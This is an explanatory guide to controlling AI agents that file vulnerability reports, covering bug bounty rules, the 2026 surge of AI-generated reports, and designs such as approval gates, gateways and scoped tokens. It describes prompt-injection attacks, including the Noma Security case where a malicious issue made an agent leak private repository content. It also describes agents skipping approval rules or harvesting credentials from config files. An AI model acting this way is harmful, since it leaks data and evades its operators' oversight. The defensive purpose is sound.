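# Safe Agent Access to Security-Report Submission Tools: Drafts, Approval, Validation and Rate Limits

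## Security reports, the systems that receive them, and how agents go wrong

A security report is a written claim, with evidence, that a named product has a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone get around the product's security rules. The sender addresses it to a person or organization that can fix the flaw or coordinate a fix. For most of the practice's history, human researchers found the flaws and wrote the reports. AI agents now do both, and some file reports that nobody has read first. A filed report takes up the recipient's time even when it is wrong, and the sender cannot fully retract it. Anyone who runs such an agent therefore has to decide what checks, if any, a report must pass before the agent can send it.

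### From finding to fix

Suppose an agent at a small security firm finds that a web application shows one customer's invoices to another. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the usual names for the parties in coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The firm is the finder and, once it tells someone, the reporter. The company that makes the application is the vendor, and the organizations that run it and will have to install the fix are the deployers. A coordinator helps the others work together, for instance when a vendor does not answer or one flaw affects many vendors. The parties generally keep the flaw quiet while the vendor works on a fix, because a public warning with no remedy can give attackers the advantage.

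The firm needs somewhere to send its report. Many vendors publish a standing program that states which products are in scope, what the rules are and whether the vendor pays. Some run the program themselves, while others use a bug bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which receives reports for many companies and often reads them first. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, may have only a mailing list or a private form.

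On HackerOne, a report starts in the state "new", according to HackerOne's *Report States*. It then goes through triage, the first assessment of whether it is valid, previously unreported, in scope and urgent. A triager who cannot reproduce the flaw asks for more information, and the report closes automatically if it stays in that state for more than 30 days. If the triager confirms the flaw, the report goes to the vendor's engineers, who write a fix. The reporter may test the fix before the report becomes "resolved". Other reports end as informative (true, but no action needed), duplicate, not applicable or spam. If the parties agree to publication, it normally follows the fix, and deployers then install the update.

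### How an agent comes to hold a submit tool

An agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools. Without tools, a language model can only propose steps for the user to carry out. Each tool call is a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model. The function often passes the request to an API (application programming interface), through which one program accepts requests from another.

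A single web request is enough to file a report through HackerOne's API, according to HackerOne's *Hacker Resources*. The request carries the account's username and secret token, and four required fields: the program, a title, a description of the flaw, and its impact. Severity, type of weakness, and affected asset are optional. These fields together are the payload. If the server accepts the payload, it creates a report in the state "new".

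The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Under the current specification, the model can discover and call tools on its own, and a person "SHOULD" be able to deny a call, but application builders can choose how, or whether, to ask for approval (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

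Glama's *HackerOne MCP Server*, an entry in a public directory, describes an unofficial server that connects an agent to a researcher's HackerOne account. Once the user generates a token and pastes it into a configuration file, the agent gains sixteen tools. Thirteen only read data, such as program scope, past reports and earnings. The other three submit, comment on and withdraw reports. All sixteen use the same token, so a researcher who only wants the agent to check a program's scope also gives it the ability to submit reports. HackerOne offers organizations its own MCP server, which has only read-only tools.

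Agents were filing reports before this year's surge. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* reports more than 1,100 submissions from autonomous "hackbots" during the period covered by the company's 2025 annual report. Nearly half were valid, a higher rate than for the platform as a whole in 2026, so automation does not by itself make a report bad.

### Why submission is unlike most tool calls

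Most of an agent's mistaken tool calls, such as a useless search or an edit that breaks a test file, affect only its operator. A mistaken security report wastes the time of an outsider who never agreed to supervise the agent. It may also contain working instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw.

A report also goes out under somebody's name. HackerOne's *Reputation* describes a scheme in which a researcher starts with 100 points, gains 7 for a confirmed report, and loses 5 for one that the program closes as not applicable and 10 for spam. Ten spam reports would take a new account to zero. As the score drops, the platform limits how many reports the researcher can submit.

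Withdrawing a report after submission helps only a little. A HackerOne reporter can close a report until the program marks it as triaged, and loses no points for closing it as not applicable. But closing a report only changes its status. The recipient still has the text and may have already read it or copied it into other systems. Reporters who email a maintainer can't close the report at all.

### Six ways to go wrong

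The most obvious failure is the false report. Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, gives examples in *Agents vs. agents*. Several of its features fetch web addresses by design, and reporters describe this as server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports Elastic receives describe flooding a service with requests, which its program excludes. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, GitHub security engineer Jarom Brown complained of similar problems, including reports with no proof of concept, attacks that work only in theory, and findings already on GitHub's published list of ineligible ones. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, Sophos security chief Ross McKerchar said that even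 experienced researchers were "sometimes getting led on by the agents".

A true report can still go to the wrong place. Vendors assemble products from other people's components, so the company whose name is on the application may not be the one that can fix the flaw. Worse, an agent with access to a code-hosting site may post the details as a public issue. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes how Anil Madhavapeddy published a fix for a flaw in an OCaml web library and within ten minutes saw probes for that exact flaw on his own server. An AI model had written him an exploit in under a minute from a vague description. A public issue with full reproduction steps would give attackers far more information.

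The evidence in a report can also expose secrets. To prove that one customer can see another's invoices, an agent may paste in a recorded web request with a live session token, or the invoices themselves. The recipient then holds data it should never have had, and that data becomes public if the parties later publish the report.

Duplicates arise because many people run the same tools on the same code. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called the project's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason, Help Net Security reported. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026) reports that HackerOne saw the same pattern in programs that cover open-source code. An agent can also create a duplicate by resending a report when the connection drops before the reply arrives.

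Even harmless-looking reports become a problem in large numbers. Bugcrowd traced a flood of reports to novices with agents, automated pipelines that submit near-identical texts in bulk, and security firms that were training AI systems. Those firms sent thin reports from several accounts and used the triagers' verdicts as a training signal, so Bugcrowd's staff were labeling data without having agreed to it. Other researchers wait longer as a result. HackerOne now puts people with a good record first and lets lower-signal submissions wait longer, a tradeoff its chief executive defends in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026).

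The last failure is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text planted by an attacker as an instruction. Agents that hunt for flaws are exposed to it because they read a great deal that strangers wrote, including source code, comments and web pages. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* recounts how the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection against AI tools that read GitHub issues and pull requests, and showed that an attacker could steal access tokens and other secrets. If an agent files reports, a planted line might make it change the recipient, play down a real flaw or add a password to the evidence. A report that quotes the planted line can also carry the injection to an agent that triages reports. Elastic considers injection through report text the most likely attack on its own triage agent.

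### The load in 2026

*The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026) reports that HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier and a record at the time. About 25% were valid, a share that had held steady as submissions rose.

The figures imply about 26,700 submissions in March 2025, of which about 6,700 were valid, and about 11,700 valid submissions in March 2026. Because the valid share held steady as the total grew, programs had roughly 5,000 more real flaws to deal with in March 2026 than a year earlier, and roughly 15,000 more reports to read and reject. Fixes rose by only 19%. HackerOne (2026) used the same two percentages in April to launch a commercial validation service, which is a reason to be cautious about its talk of crisis, but hardly a reason to doubt the count. In its annual report, HackerOne (2026) also found that the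 number of valid reports still open grew 131% from 2024 to 2026.

Bugcrowd's experience was worse. By March its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, even excluding legitimate reports from traditional workflows. Computing described this as a quadrupling of submissions, most of them false or poor. But a queue consists of reports waiting for review, and it also grows when triage slows down, so the 334% figure is not directly comparable with HackerOne's.

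The surge has continued. Lee wrote in November that the third quarter of 2026 was HackerOne's busiest on record, 130% above the year before and 22% above the second quarter. The ratio of good reports to bad was improving, but by then HackerOne had begun to require identity checks, and its agents were processing close to half of all reports. Lee dates the AI-driven volume to February 2026 and calls January a "human-only" era. That division is too sharp, because hackbots were already active in 2025. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) also suggests a more gradual change. Researchers told Wordfence, which runs a bounty program for WordPress software, that they had used AI for 16% of the vulnerabilities they reported in late November 2025 and for about 66% by the following spring.

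Better reports do not necessarily reduce maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl and had ended its bounty payments because of junk reports, said in April that junk was no longer a problem. But Stenberg warned that so many good reports were now arriving that they would worsen the overload on maintainers.

### What one report costs its recipient

Elastic's program received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. A senior engineer there needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report. At that rate, all the reports would take 695 to 1,390 hours, or about one engineer's full working time for those six months. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu writes that manual triage at the software company Splunk could take two or three hours a report, and five or six for a complex case.

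Elastic built a triage agent to cut this down. It works through eight stages:

1. Summarize what the reporter claims.
2. Judge whether the behavior is a security flaw at all.
3. Ask who could realistically exploit it, and what that attacker could already do.
4. Check that Elastic still maintains the product and version.
5. Score the severity independently.
6. Decide whether an automated test could reproduce the flaw.
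7. Recommend whether to reproduce it, accept it as theoretical, reject it or ask for more.
8. Reread the analysis for signs that it has simply adopted the reporter's framing.

A separate AI reviewer then assesses the report before seeing the first analysis. If the two assessments fundamentally disagree, the report goes straight to a person. If a test seems worthwhile, a second, disposable machine runs the reporter's steps. The analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 and a reproduction costs $0.80 to $4.90. The total is typically about $2.

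On 764 past reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with the human decision 85% of the time. That is useful, but it probably overstates how well the system works, because Elastic tuned the rules on its whole history of 3,317 reports and does not say that it excluded the 764. Programs also reject most reports, so a system can score well on agreement by rejecting a lot. Precision, the share of the system's acceptances that people had also accepted, is a harder test. On a tuning sample of 300 reports, it rose from 52% to only 68%. Elastic has not yet published results for new reports. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions also adopted the reporter's language without checking it, which is a problem when language models write so many of the reports.

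An engineer still decides what happens to each report, so the $2 is in addition to the cost of the engineer's time, though the engineer spends less time reading. Elastic's agent cannot contact anyone outside the company. It writes its analysis to storage, and separate software that holds the HackerOne token posts the analysis as an internal comment for the engineer.

### The controls, in the order a report meets them

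A sender can separate writing from sending in the same way. The controls on that side are:

1. Separated credentials. The agent has no token that can send a report, so an attacker who tricks it gains no power to file.
2. A draft-only mode, in which the agent can create and edit a report but has no means of sending it.
3. Checks on required fields and evidence, which stop a draft that lacks reproduction steps, names the wrong product or contains a password.
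4. Staging and an approval gate. The finished draft waits in an internal queue until a reviewer on the sending side releases or rejects that exact payload.
5. Limits on volume: a rate limit on how many reports go out in a given period, and an open-report cap on how many may await resolution at once.
6. A safe final send. An idempotency key, a unique label on the request, lets a receiving server that supports it recognize a retry and not create a second report, and a log keeps what went out and who approved it.

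## What recipients require of AI-assisted reports

The sender's checks have to produce reports that recipients will accept. Several large recipients now publish rules on AI. They usually want a person who answers for the report and a demonstration that the flaw is real, and they rarely object to the use of AI. Some also restrict automated testing, and at least one, the curl project, has asked reporters whether they used AI. On a bug bounty platform, an agent's operator has to follow both the platform's rules and those of the individual program.

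### A person who answers for the report

Under HackerOne's *Code of Conduct*, hackbots "must not operate in a fully autonomous manner". Human experts have to investigate, validate and confirm each finding before it goes to a program. Approving a draft without establishing that the flaw exists does not meet this requirement. Within this limit, HackerOne encourages the use of AI throughout the work, and a hackbot's operator can collect the same bounty as someone who found the flaw by hand.

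HackerOne punishes bulk submission of unverified reports more harshly than unsafe testing. The first offense brings a final warning, the second a 12-month ban and the third a permanent one. A researcher who disrupts a customer's service gets an educational notice and three warnings before the first ban. HackerOne describes these penalties as minimums and can impose harsher ones.

HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026) allow each member one account and make the member responsible for everything that happens on it. Since May 11, 2026, HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) have also required a company to identify itself as commercial and name at least one owner who can legally represent it. The owner must pass an identity check every twelve months. The small firm whose agent found the exposed invoices therefore can't spread its reports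 over its employees' personal accounts.

The commercial terms bar companies from putting non-public information from the platform, "including vulnerability details or credentials", into third-party AI tools unless HackerOne or the customer allows it. This could affect many agents. If a company's agent runs on another company's model, giving that model a private program's scope or a triager's reply would appear to break the rule, because both come from the platform. The rule would not appear to cover the company's own findings, which do not.

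Bugcrowd also holds the human researcher responsible for accuracy. A researcher whose account has ten or more invalid reports must prove that an individual owns and operates it before submitting again. Bugcrowd reviews an account after ten invalid reports in a row, and may suspend it for 30 days if the cause was automated output that nobody had properly validated. It also forbids researchers to use automation to "squat" on common types of flaw when a program launches, by filing early without demonstrating any impact. HackerOne checks identity sooner, before a researcher's first submission to a paying program, but Lee notes that programs without bounties remain open to everyone.

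An identity check makes a ban harder to escape, though it has no effect on whether a report is true. The check matters when a banned operator could otherwise open another account in minutes.

### A demonstration that works

HackerOne closes a report as not applicable if it has no proof of concept, if nobody can reproduce the flaw, or if the only evidence is a video. Anthropic's HackerOne policy for its own products (May 7, 2026 version) similarly tells researchers to "validate all vulnerabilities and provide a working proof of concept". Anthropic may close false or theoretical reports as not applicable if an automated scanner or an AI generated them.

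The same policy requires researchers to register test accounts with their HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne username to every web request they send. An operator has to set this up before the agent starts testing, because no check on the finished report can satisfy these requirements.

GitHub tightened its rules in May 2026. It now requires submitters to validate AI-assisted findings and include a working proof of concept that shows concrete security impact, Help Net Security reported. GitHub's *Raising the bar* says that the quality of the work matters, whether or not the submitter used AI.

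Google made a similar change in March, asking for "higher-quality proof", such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its service for finding crashes by feeding programs malformed input. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quotes that request but opens with the broader claim that Google will no longer accept AI-generated submissions to its open-source program. When Google later revised its bounties, it said the most effective reports were concise and contained only a reproducer and the files needed to validate and route the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. That preference makes sense now that people can use a language model to produce pages of plausible explanation with almost no effort.

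A demonstration can still run perfectly and show something other than a vulnerability. In May 2026 curl received a scan of its code by Mythos, an Anthropic model, which listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours' work, Stenberg and the curl security team accepted one, with low severity. Of the other four, three described behavior that curl's documentation already covered, and one was an ordinary bug. One scan is a small sample, but it is a good reason not to treat an agent's "confirmed" as validation.

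### Saying that AI was used

In May 2025 curl began asking every reporter on HackerOne whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the submission. Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to check that a person understood the report. Stenberg wrote in the announcement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that the project had not yet received a single valid report made with AI help.

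By 2026, asking whether a reporter had used AI was of little use to curl. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every report involved AI and that reporters rarely named the tool, but "really, we don't care". HackerOne's conduct rules and commercial terms contain no general duty to label AI-assisted reports. A commercial account shows that a company is behind the report, not that an agent wrote it. Individual programs can still ask whether AI was used, so an operator should be able to answer.

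### Programs that restrict automation

Individual programs can be stricter than the platform. The *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of pwnkit, an AI agent for security testing, tried to measure how many are. It used HackerOne's API on May 6 to list the 590 programs visible to a logged-in researcher. It then searched each program's policy for words such as "automated", "scanner" and "fuzz" near phrases such as "not allowed", and sorted the programs into four groups.

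| Policy on automation | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bans it | 131 | 22.2% |
| Discourages it or urges caution | 198 | 33.6% |
| Does not mention it | 259 | 43.9% |
| Explicitly allows it, with a rate limit | 2 | 0.3% |

pwnkit stresses the two programs in the last row and estimates that about 200 are realistically open to agents. It reaches that number by adding the two programs to the 198 that discourage automation, while leaving out the 259 that do not mention it. That is an odd choice. HackerOne permits AI tools by default, so in a program with no rule of its own, the platform's rule applies: AI is allowed if a person validates the findings. On the audit's own counts, 22% of programs ban automation and the other 78% leave at least some room for it.

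Even the 22% is uncertain, because keyword matching can misread a policy. Anthropic's policy mentions automated scanners only to warn that the company may close their false or theoretical reports, and a keyword search could misclassify that as a ban on scanning. A real ban on scanners concerns the traffic an agent sends to a live system, and does not necessarily exclude a report that someone wrote with AI after reading source code. Outsiders cannot check the sorting because pwnkit keeps the underlying data private as competitive intelligence. The audit also wrongly says that HackerOne's commercial terms require companies to flag agent-generated submissions.

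Of the 590 programs, 135 had paused submissions, so an agent should check a program's status just before sending a report. Of the 292 programs that paid bounties, 23 returned no usable list of in-scope assets through the API, and their real scope was in the policy text. An agent that relies on the API data would skip these programs or, if it guessed the scope, might test something off limits. A person should read the policy before the agent starts work.

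### What happened at curl

curl shows how quickly a recipient's rules can change. It started its bounty program in 2019, and by January 2026 the program had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid researchers more than $100,000. Over the earlier years, more than 15% of submissions turned out to be real vulnerabilities. From the start of 2025 the share fell below 5%.

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) gave three reasons for closing the program at the end of January: AI-generated junk, worse reports from people, and reporters who argued at length for their findings but rarely helped fix them. He hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to make things up. People had suggested charging a fee per report, but Stenberg thought international payments would be a burden and might deter people with real findings. curl's trouble was not typical at the time, as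 HackerOne's figures showed that report volumes at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, had stayed flat or fallen slightly.

curl also left HackerOne for GitHub's private reporting feature, and soon regretted it. GitHub sent the full text of each report by email, gave the team no way to publish invalid reports, and had no labels for marking junk. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, announced a return to HackerOne from March 1, still without payment.

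By April, when Stenberg declared the junk problem over, the confirmed share had recovered to 15 or 16%, but the workload had not fallen because reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. For every 100 reports curl received in 2025, fewer than 5 were real vulnerabilities and more than 95 were not. In the same length of time in spring 2026, it would have received about 200 reports, including about 30 real vulnerabilities. More of the other 170 described genuine bugs than before, but someone still had to read them all.

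It is unclear whether ending payments improved the reports, because too much else changed at once. curl switched platforms twice within about a month, and Lee dates the release of more capable AI models to February. Better models could account for much of the improvement even if the reporters' motives did not change.

By Stenberg's later count, reports had risen to more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and they took up almost all his working time. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), he announced that the project would take no vulnerability reports during July, on HackerOne or by email. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he called the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while". The maintainers had feared a flood of reports when they reopened on August 3, but only seven came in the first week, according to the August 8, 2026 entry of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg's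 mailing-list diary. One was a new vulnerability, of low severity. Some junk still arrived, and in the August 14 entry Stenberg described banning a researcher whose AI had badly misled him.

Stenberg now complains that reports are too long, running to hundreds of repetitive lines. AI tools also still struggle to tell a bug from a vulnerability and to judge severity. Stenberg writes that a good report starts with a short paragraph in which a person explains the problem, followed by the full report. A sending system could easily require the reviewer to write that paragraph, which would require understanding the finding.

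Linus Torvalds wants people who find Linux bugs with AI to read the documentation and create a patch, as well as write a clear report. This would not stop the duplicate reports he complained of, but a duplicate with a working fix is at least of some use to the maintainer.

### Google closes one route

Google's requirement for better proof did not solve its problem with invalid reports. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which covers projects such as Go and Angular. Google said automated submissions had risen sharply and most were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It had already warned in March about a surge of AI-generated reports, including hallucinated bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has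 too many reports*).

The freeze is partial. Google still accepts reports of supply-chain weaknesses, meaning flaws in how it builds and distributes the open-source software, and will process anything submitted before October, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Researchers can report some flaws in Google Cloud repositories through a separate program. Poireault describes the suspension as lasting until 2027, but Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of that year and has not set a date for reopening. Meanwhile, it directs researchers to its other bounties and to a program that pays for security improvements to its open-source code.

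Google has not published the number of reports behind the decision, so outsiders can't tell how many good ones it is giving up. The freeze applies both to careless senders and to those who validate everything. An agent whose configuration still has the old address could keep filing to a program that no longer takes such reports.

### The case for accepting AI-assisted reports

Lee, who runs operations at HackerOne, argues that some AI-assisted reports are "genuinely valuable", with new findings and real security impact, and that recipients should filter reports without discarding these. HackerOne makes money from such reports, so it has a financial interest in that view. Stenberg, who has no such interest, reaches much the same conclusion. He writes that real vulnerabilities are dangerous whichever tool found them, and that a project that ignored them would betray its users.

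Lee has evidence that a well-funded recipient can cope. In October 2026 HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours and moved reports out of the "new" state at about 2.4 times the rate of a year earlier. It added staff and used agents to close clear-cut cases, which a person reviews if the researcher comments on the closure. curl, which has only a small team, had to stop for a month.

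Filtering AI-assisted reports is better than refusing them if the recipient has the resources to filter. Whether other recipients can keep accepting reports depends largely on how much checking senders do before submitting them.

### When the law sets a deadline

So far the pressure has all been toward sending less and checking more. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds pressure to send quickly. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The Act sets three steps:

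1. An early warning within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the exploitation.
2. A fuller notification within 72 hours of the same moment, covering the product, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and any measures that users can take.
3. A final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, with the severity and impact of the flaw and details of the fix.

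Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Manufacturers file through a single reporting platform, and the Act makes ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, responsible for it. The notification goes to ENISA and a national incident response team.

The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw before the deadline starts, so an agent's discovery alone does not start it. The duty falls on the manufacturer, so the small firm that found the invoice flaw in someone else's application has no such deadline. But if the firm's report contains evidence of an attack, the manufacturer may have to act within a day of learning of it.

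A slow approval step becomes a legal risk for a manufacturer that uses an agent to prepare these notifications. An early warning needs far less detail than a bounty report, and it should not wait for a complete proof of concept. The agent can assemble the known facts while a person decides whether the evidence of exploitation is reliable. Someone with authority to make that decision has to be available at night and on weekends too.

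## Keeping the power to send away from the agent

Most of these rules assume that a person decides when a report goes out. The easiest safeguard, writing "always ask before submitting" in the agent's instructions, can fail because a language model may stop following the rule during a long task, treat the current case as an exception, or be manipulated by a prompt injection. If the agent has a working submit tool when this happens, the report goes out without a person's approval.

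An agent without access to the sending account's credential cannot submit through that account, whatever it has read. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes tokens as "imported capabilities" that limit what each part of a system can do to the outside world. The operator's configuration determines which part gets which token.

An agent that cannot send reports through that account may still reach a recipient with a browser or an email tool, so the operator has to close those routes too.

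### An agent with a submit tool

The simplest arrangement gives the agent a tool that files reports directly, as the unofficial HackerOne server listed on Glama does. The server runs on the user's computer and holds the user's token. When the agent calls `submit_report`, the server attaches the token and sends the request to HackerOne. A person can approve or stop the submission only if the AI application asks first. A second tool, `submit_report_intent`, turns a saved draft into an official report.

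*h1mcp* (uunw, 2026) is a similar server whose direct submission tool comes with the advice "prefer draft flow". In that flow, the agent has tools to save a report as a local file, reread it, edit it and submit it, so it can still send the report by itself. Another tool lets the agent request public disclosure of a report.

Removing the submit tools helps, but the token is still on the machine. h1mcp's instructions put it in the application's configuration file, and one suggested command writes it to a project file that the whole team shares. An agent that can run shell commands could read the token and submit a report with a single web request. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, a prompt-injected agent can search configuration files, SSH keys, process information and logs for credentials.

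The same weakness can affect a server with no write tools. AxiomSec's *hackerone-mcp* provides read-only tools and leaves submission to the user, which is a much better default. But the server still logs in to the researcher's account, so the operator has to keep the server's credential out of the agent's reach.

### A gateway that checks each call

A gateway is software that sits between the agent and the server. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway, which looks up the rule for that tool and either forwards the call or refuses it. The rules run as ordinary code, so text in a scanned repository cannot override them.

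How much protection this gives depends on the rules. PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway, recommends limits on how often an agent may use the HackerOne server, such as 30 comments an hour. These limits would slow an agent stuck in a loop, but would not stop an agent from filing one bad report. An operator who wants a person to send the reports has to block the agent from submitting them at all.

Blocking one tool by name may not be enough. PolicyLayer's catalogue lists sixteen tools for the server, but `submit_report_intent` is not among them. An operator who used that list to write a rule against `submit_report` would leave `submit_report_intent` open. Refusing every tool that the operator has not expressly allowed is safer.

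A gateway can also inspect the contents of a call, for example by comparing the program's name with an approved list. This check is useful because anyone who influences what a model reads can influence the values it puts in a tool call (Syed, 2026, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*). The gateway cannot determine from those values whether the reported vulnerability is real. It also cannot control requests that bypass it, so the HackerOne token must not remain on the agent's machine.

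### A separate process that sends

In the strongest arrangement, the agent writes a structured request, and a separate process that holds the credential decides whether to carry it out. Elastic's triage agent works this way on the recipient's side.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents on tasks in code repositories, is a well-documented example. Its "safe outputs" let an agent request issues, comments and code changes without having permission to make them. It has no built-in output for HackerOne, but operators can add custom outputs, and the same design would work for security reports.

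The agent's job receives the operator's instructions and the material to work on, such as an issue written by a stranger. GitHub first cleans the stranger's text by removing control characters, neutralizing HTML tags and redacting links to untrusted domains, but this leaves a persuasive sentence in plain English unchanged.

The agent runs in a container with a read-only token. Its web traffic goes through a proxy that allows only listed domains, and the key for the AI model stays outside the container. To request an issue, the agent calls a tool named `create_issue`. A small server checks that the call has the right fields, but not whether the report is true, and adds the request to a file. The server then returns "success", although nothing on GitHub has changed yet.

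When the agent finishes, a threat-detection job downloads the file, any code changes and the workflow's original prompt. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a language model then checks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. This job has no write permissions. In the April 2026 version, the workflow stops if the model finds any of these problems or if the detection job itself fails.

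Detection uses the same AI engine as the agent by default, so both may miss the same problems. The detection model also reads the agent's output, which may repeat the injected text. Operators can add conventional scanners, such as TruffleHog for credentials, but they can also turn detection off. None of the three standard checks tests whether a reported vulnerability exists.

Requests that pass go to a job with permission to write. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out seven steps for it:

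1. Check that each request has the required fields in the right format.
2. Count the requests against the operator's maximum.
3. Clean the text.
4. Redact links to domains that the operator has not allowed, if there is such a list.
5. Check any other repository that a request names against an allowlist.
6. Resolve references to other items, such as a parent issue.
7. Call GitHub's API to make the change.

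If a request fails any of the first six steps, the job does not make the requested change. GitHub acknowledges that some problems will get through, including plausible but inappropriate content and credentials in unfamiliar formats.

The cleaning steps would need changes for security reports. The recipient may need a link to an unapproved domain to reproduce the flaw, so redacting it could make a valid report useless. The sender should also finish any cleaning before a reviewer sees the report, so that the reviewer approves the same text that is sent.

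The write job gets only the permissions its task requires. A job that creates issues, for instance, does not need permission to change code. GitHub also keeps the credentials for Jira and Linear, two outside systems for tracking work, in the privileged job, so they never reach the agent.

That job still has to handle files the agent created, and an attacker could exploit them. GitHub describes how an agent could plant Git settings in its workspace that redirect the privileged process to another repository or try to make that process run a command. The system therefore reads only a specific setting to find the repository, and checks the target before it pushes any code. A process that sends security reports should be just as careful with attachments. Anyone who needs to run a proof of concept should do so on a machine without the token.

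### Separation is not approval

A request can pass through all these stages and appear in public before any person has read it. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent's calls are requests for real actions, and the system may publish content or merge code automatically. It has a preview mode, but the operator has to turn it on.

This is deliberate. GitHub argues in its specification that manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. That argument is fair for a documentation fix in the operator's own repository, where a maintainer can reverse a mistake, but much weaker for a security report, which the sender cannot fully take back.

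In July 2026, researchers at Noma Security demonstrated an attack on an agent workflow that could read public issues and the organization's private repositories, and could post comments. A malicious issue led the agent to put private content in a public comment, SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reported. The agent posted the content with the comment tool that the operator had permitted, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), so the attacker didn't need to steal a token.

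Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that the researchers could talk their way around. Fixing the permissions seems more useful, because the same trick could not have exposed private code if the workflow had been unable to read private repositories. GitHub's October specification restricts flows from private repositories to public places by default, but an operator can opt out unless the workflow uses strict mode.

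GitHub also limits what agents read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that hides material based on its author's relationship to the repository and how the material has been vetted. The filter suits an agent that answers issues on a project its operator maintains, but it is less useful to one that looks for flaws in other people's software, because that agent has to examine untrusted code.

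### Fixing the recipient in advance

Dreadnode, a platform for running security agents, applies the same separation to vulnerability reports and adds a human decision. Its *Integrations* describes two kinds of setting. A connection holds the address and credentials for one destination, such as a HackerOne program. An action sets which type of result may go to that destination and determines the payload with a template.

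In Dreadnode, the organization enters the credential once, and several projects can use it. Dreadnode encrypts the credential and never shows its full value again. If the operator turns on "Allow agents to stage", the agent can queue findings but cannot contact the destination. A person then reviews each finding and submits or dismisses it.

A system can also keep the agent from choosing the recipient. With the unofficial HackerOne server, the agent fills in the program's name each time it calls `submit_report`, so an injected instruction could send the report to a different program. Dreadnode's *Submit reports to HackerOne* explains that its system takes the name from the saved connection. Text in the finding therefore can't change which program receives the report, though it can still change the report's contents.

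GitHub's safe outputs are inconsistent about who chooses the recipient. The operator's configuration sets the team for a new Linear issue, but the agent supplies the project for a new Jira issue. An operator therefore has to check each destination separately.

A fixed recipient makes the system less flexible. An organization that sends reports to twenty HackerOne programs needs twenty connections. The saved recipient may also be wrong, for example when the flaw is in a component that another vendor maintains. Still, the extra setup is a minor drawback, because correcting a connection is much easier than recovering a report sent to the wrong inbox.

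### Limiting what a HackerOne token can do

The sending process still needs a token, and that token should have as few permissions as possible. For an organization that files reports in its own HackerOne program, Dreadnode recommends a narrow setup:

1. Create a HackerOne group solely for this integration.
2. Give the group access to one program, starting with a sandbox program for testing.
3. Select only the "Read only" and "Report" permissions. Creating reports does not require administrator, reward or asset permissions.
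4. Create a new API token and assign it to that group alone.
5. Store the token in a secret manager and enter it in the Dreadnode connection. HackerOne shows it only once.
6. Test the connection, and confirm that it fails with the name of a program outside the group's access.

The fourth step is easy to undo by accident. A token inherits the permissions of its groups, according to HackerOne's *API Tokens*, so adding it to another group later may give it access to more programs. A token with no group has no access rights.

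The token allows more than its permission names suggest. HackerOne's *Groups and Permissions* explains that "Read only" also allows internal comments, and that "Report" allows its holder to edit existing reports. Anyone who stole this token could read about unfixed flaws in the program and tamper with the reports. The agent should not have this token, even for looking things up. Restricting HackerOne API traffic by IP address can also make a stolen token harder to use elsewhere.

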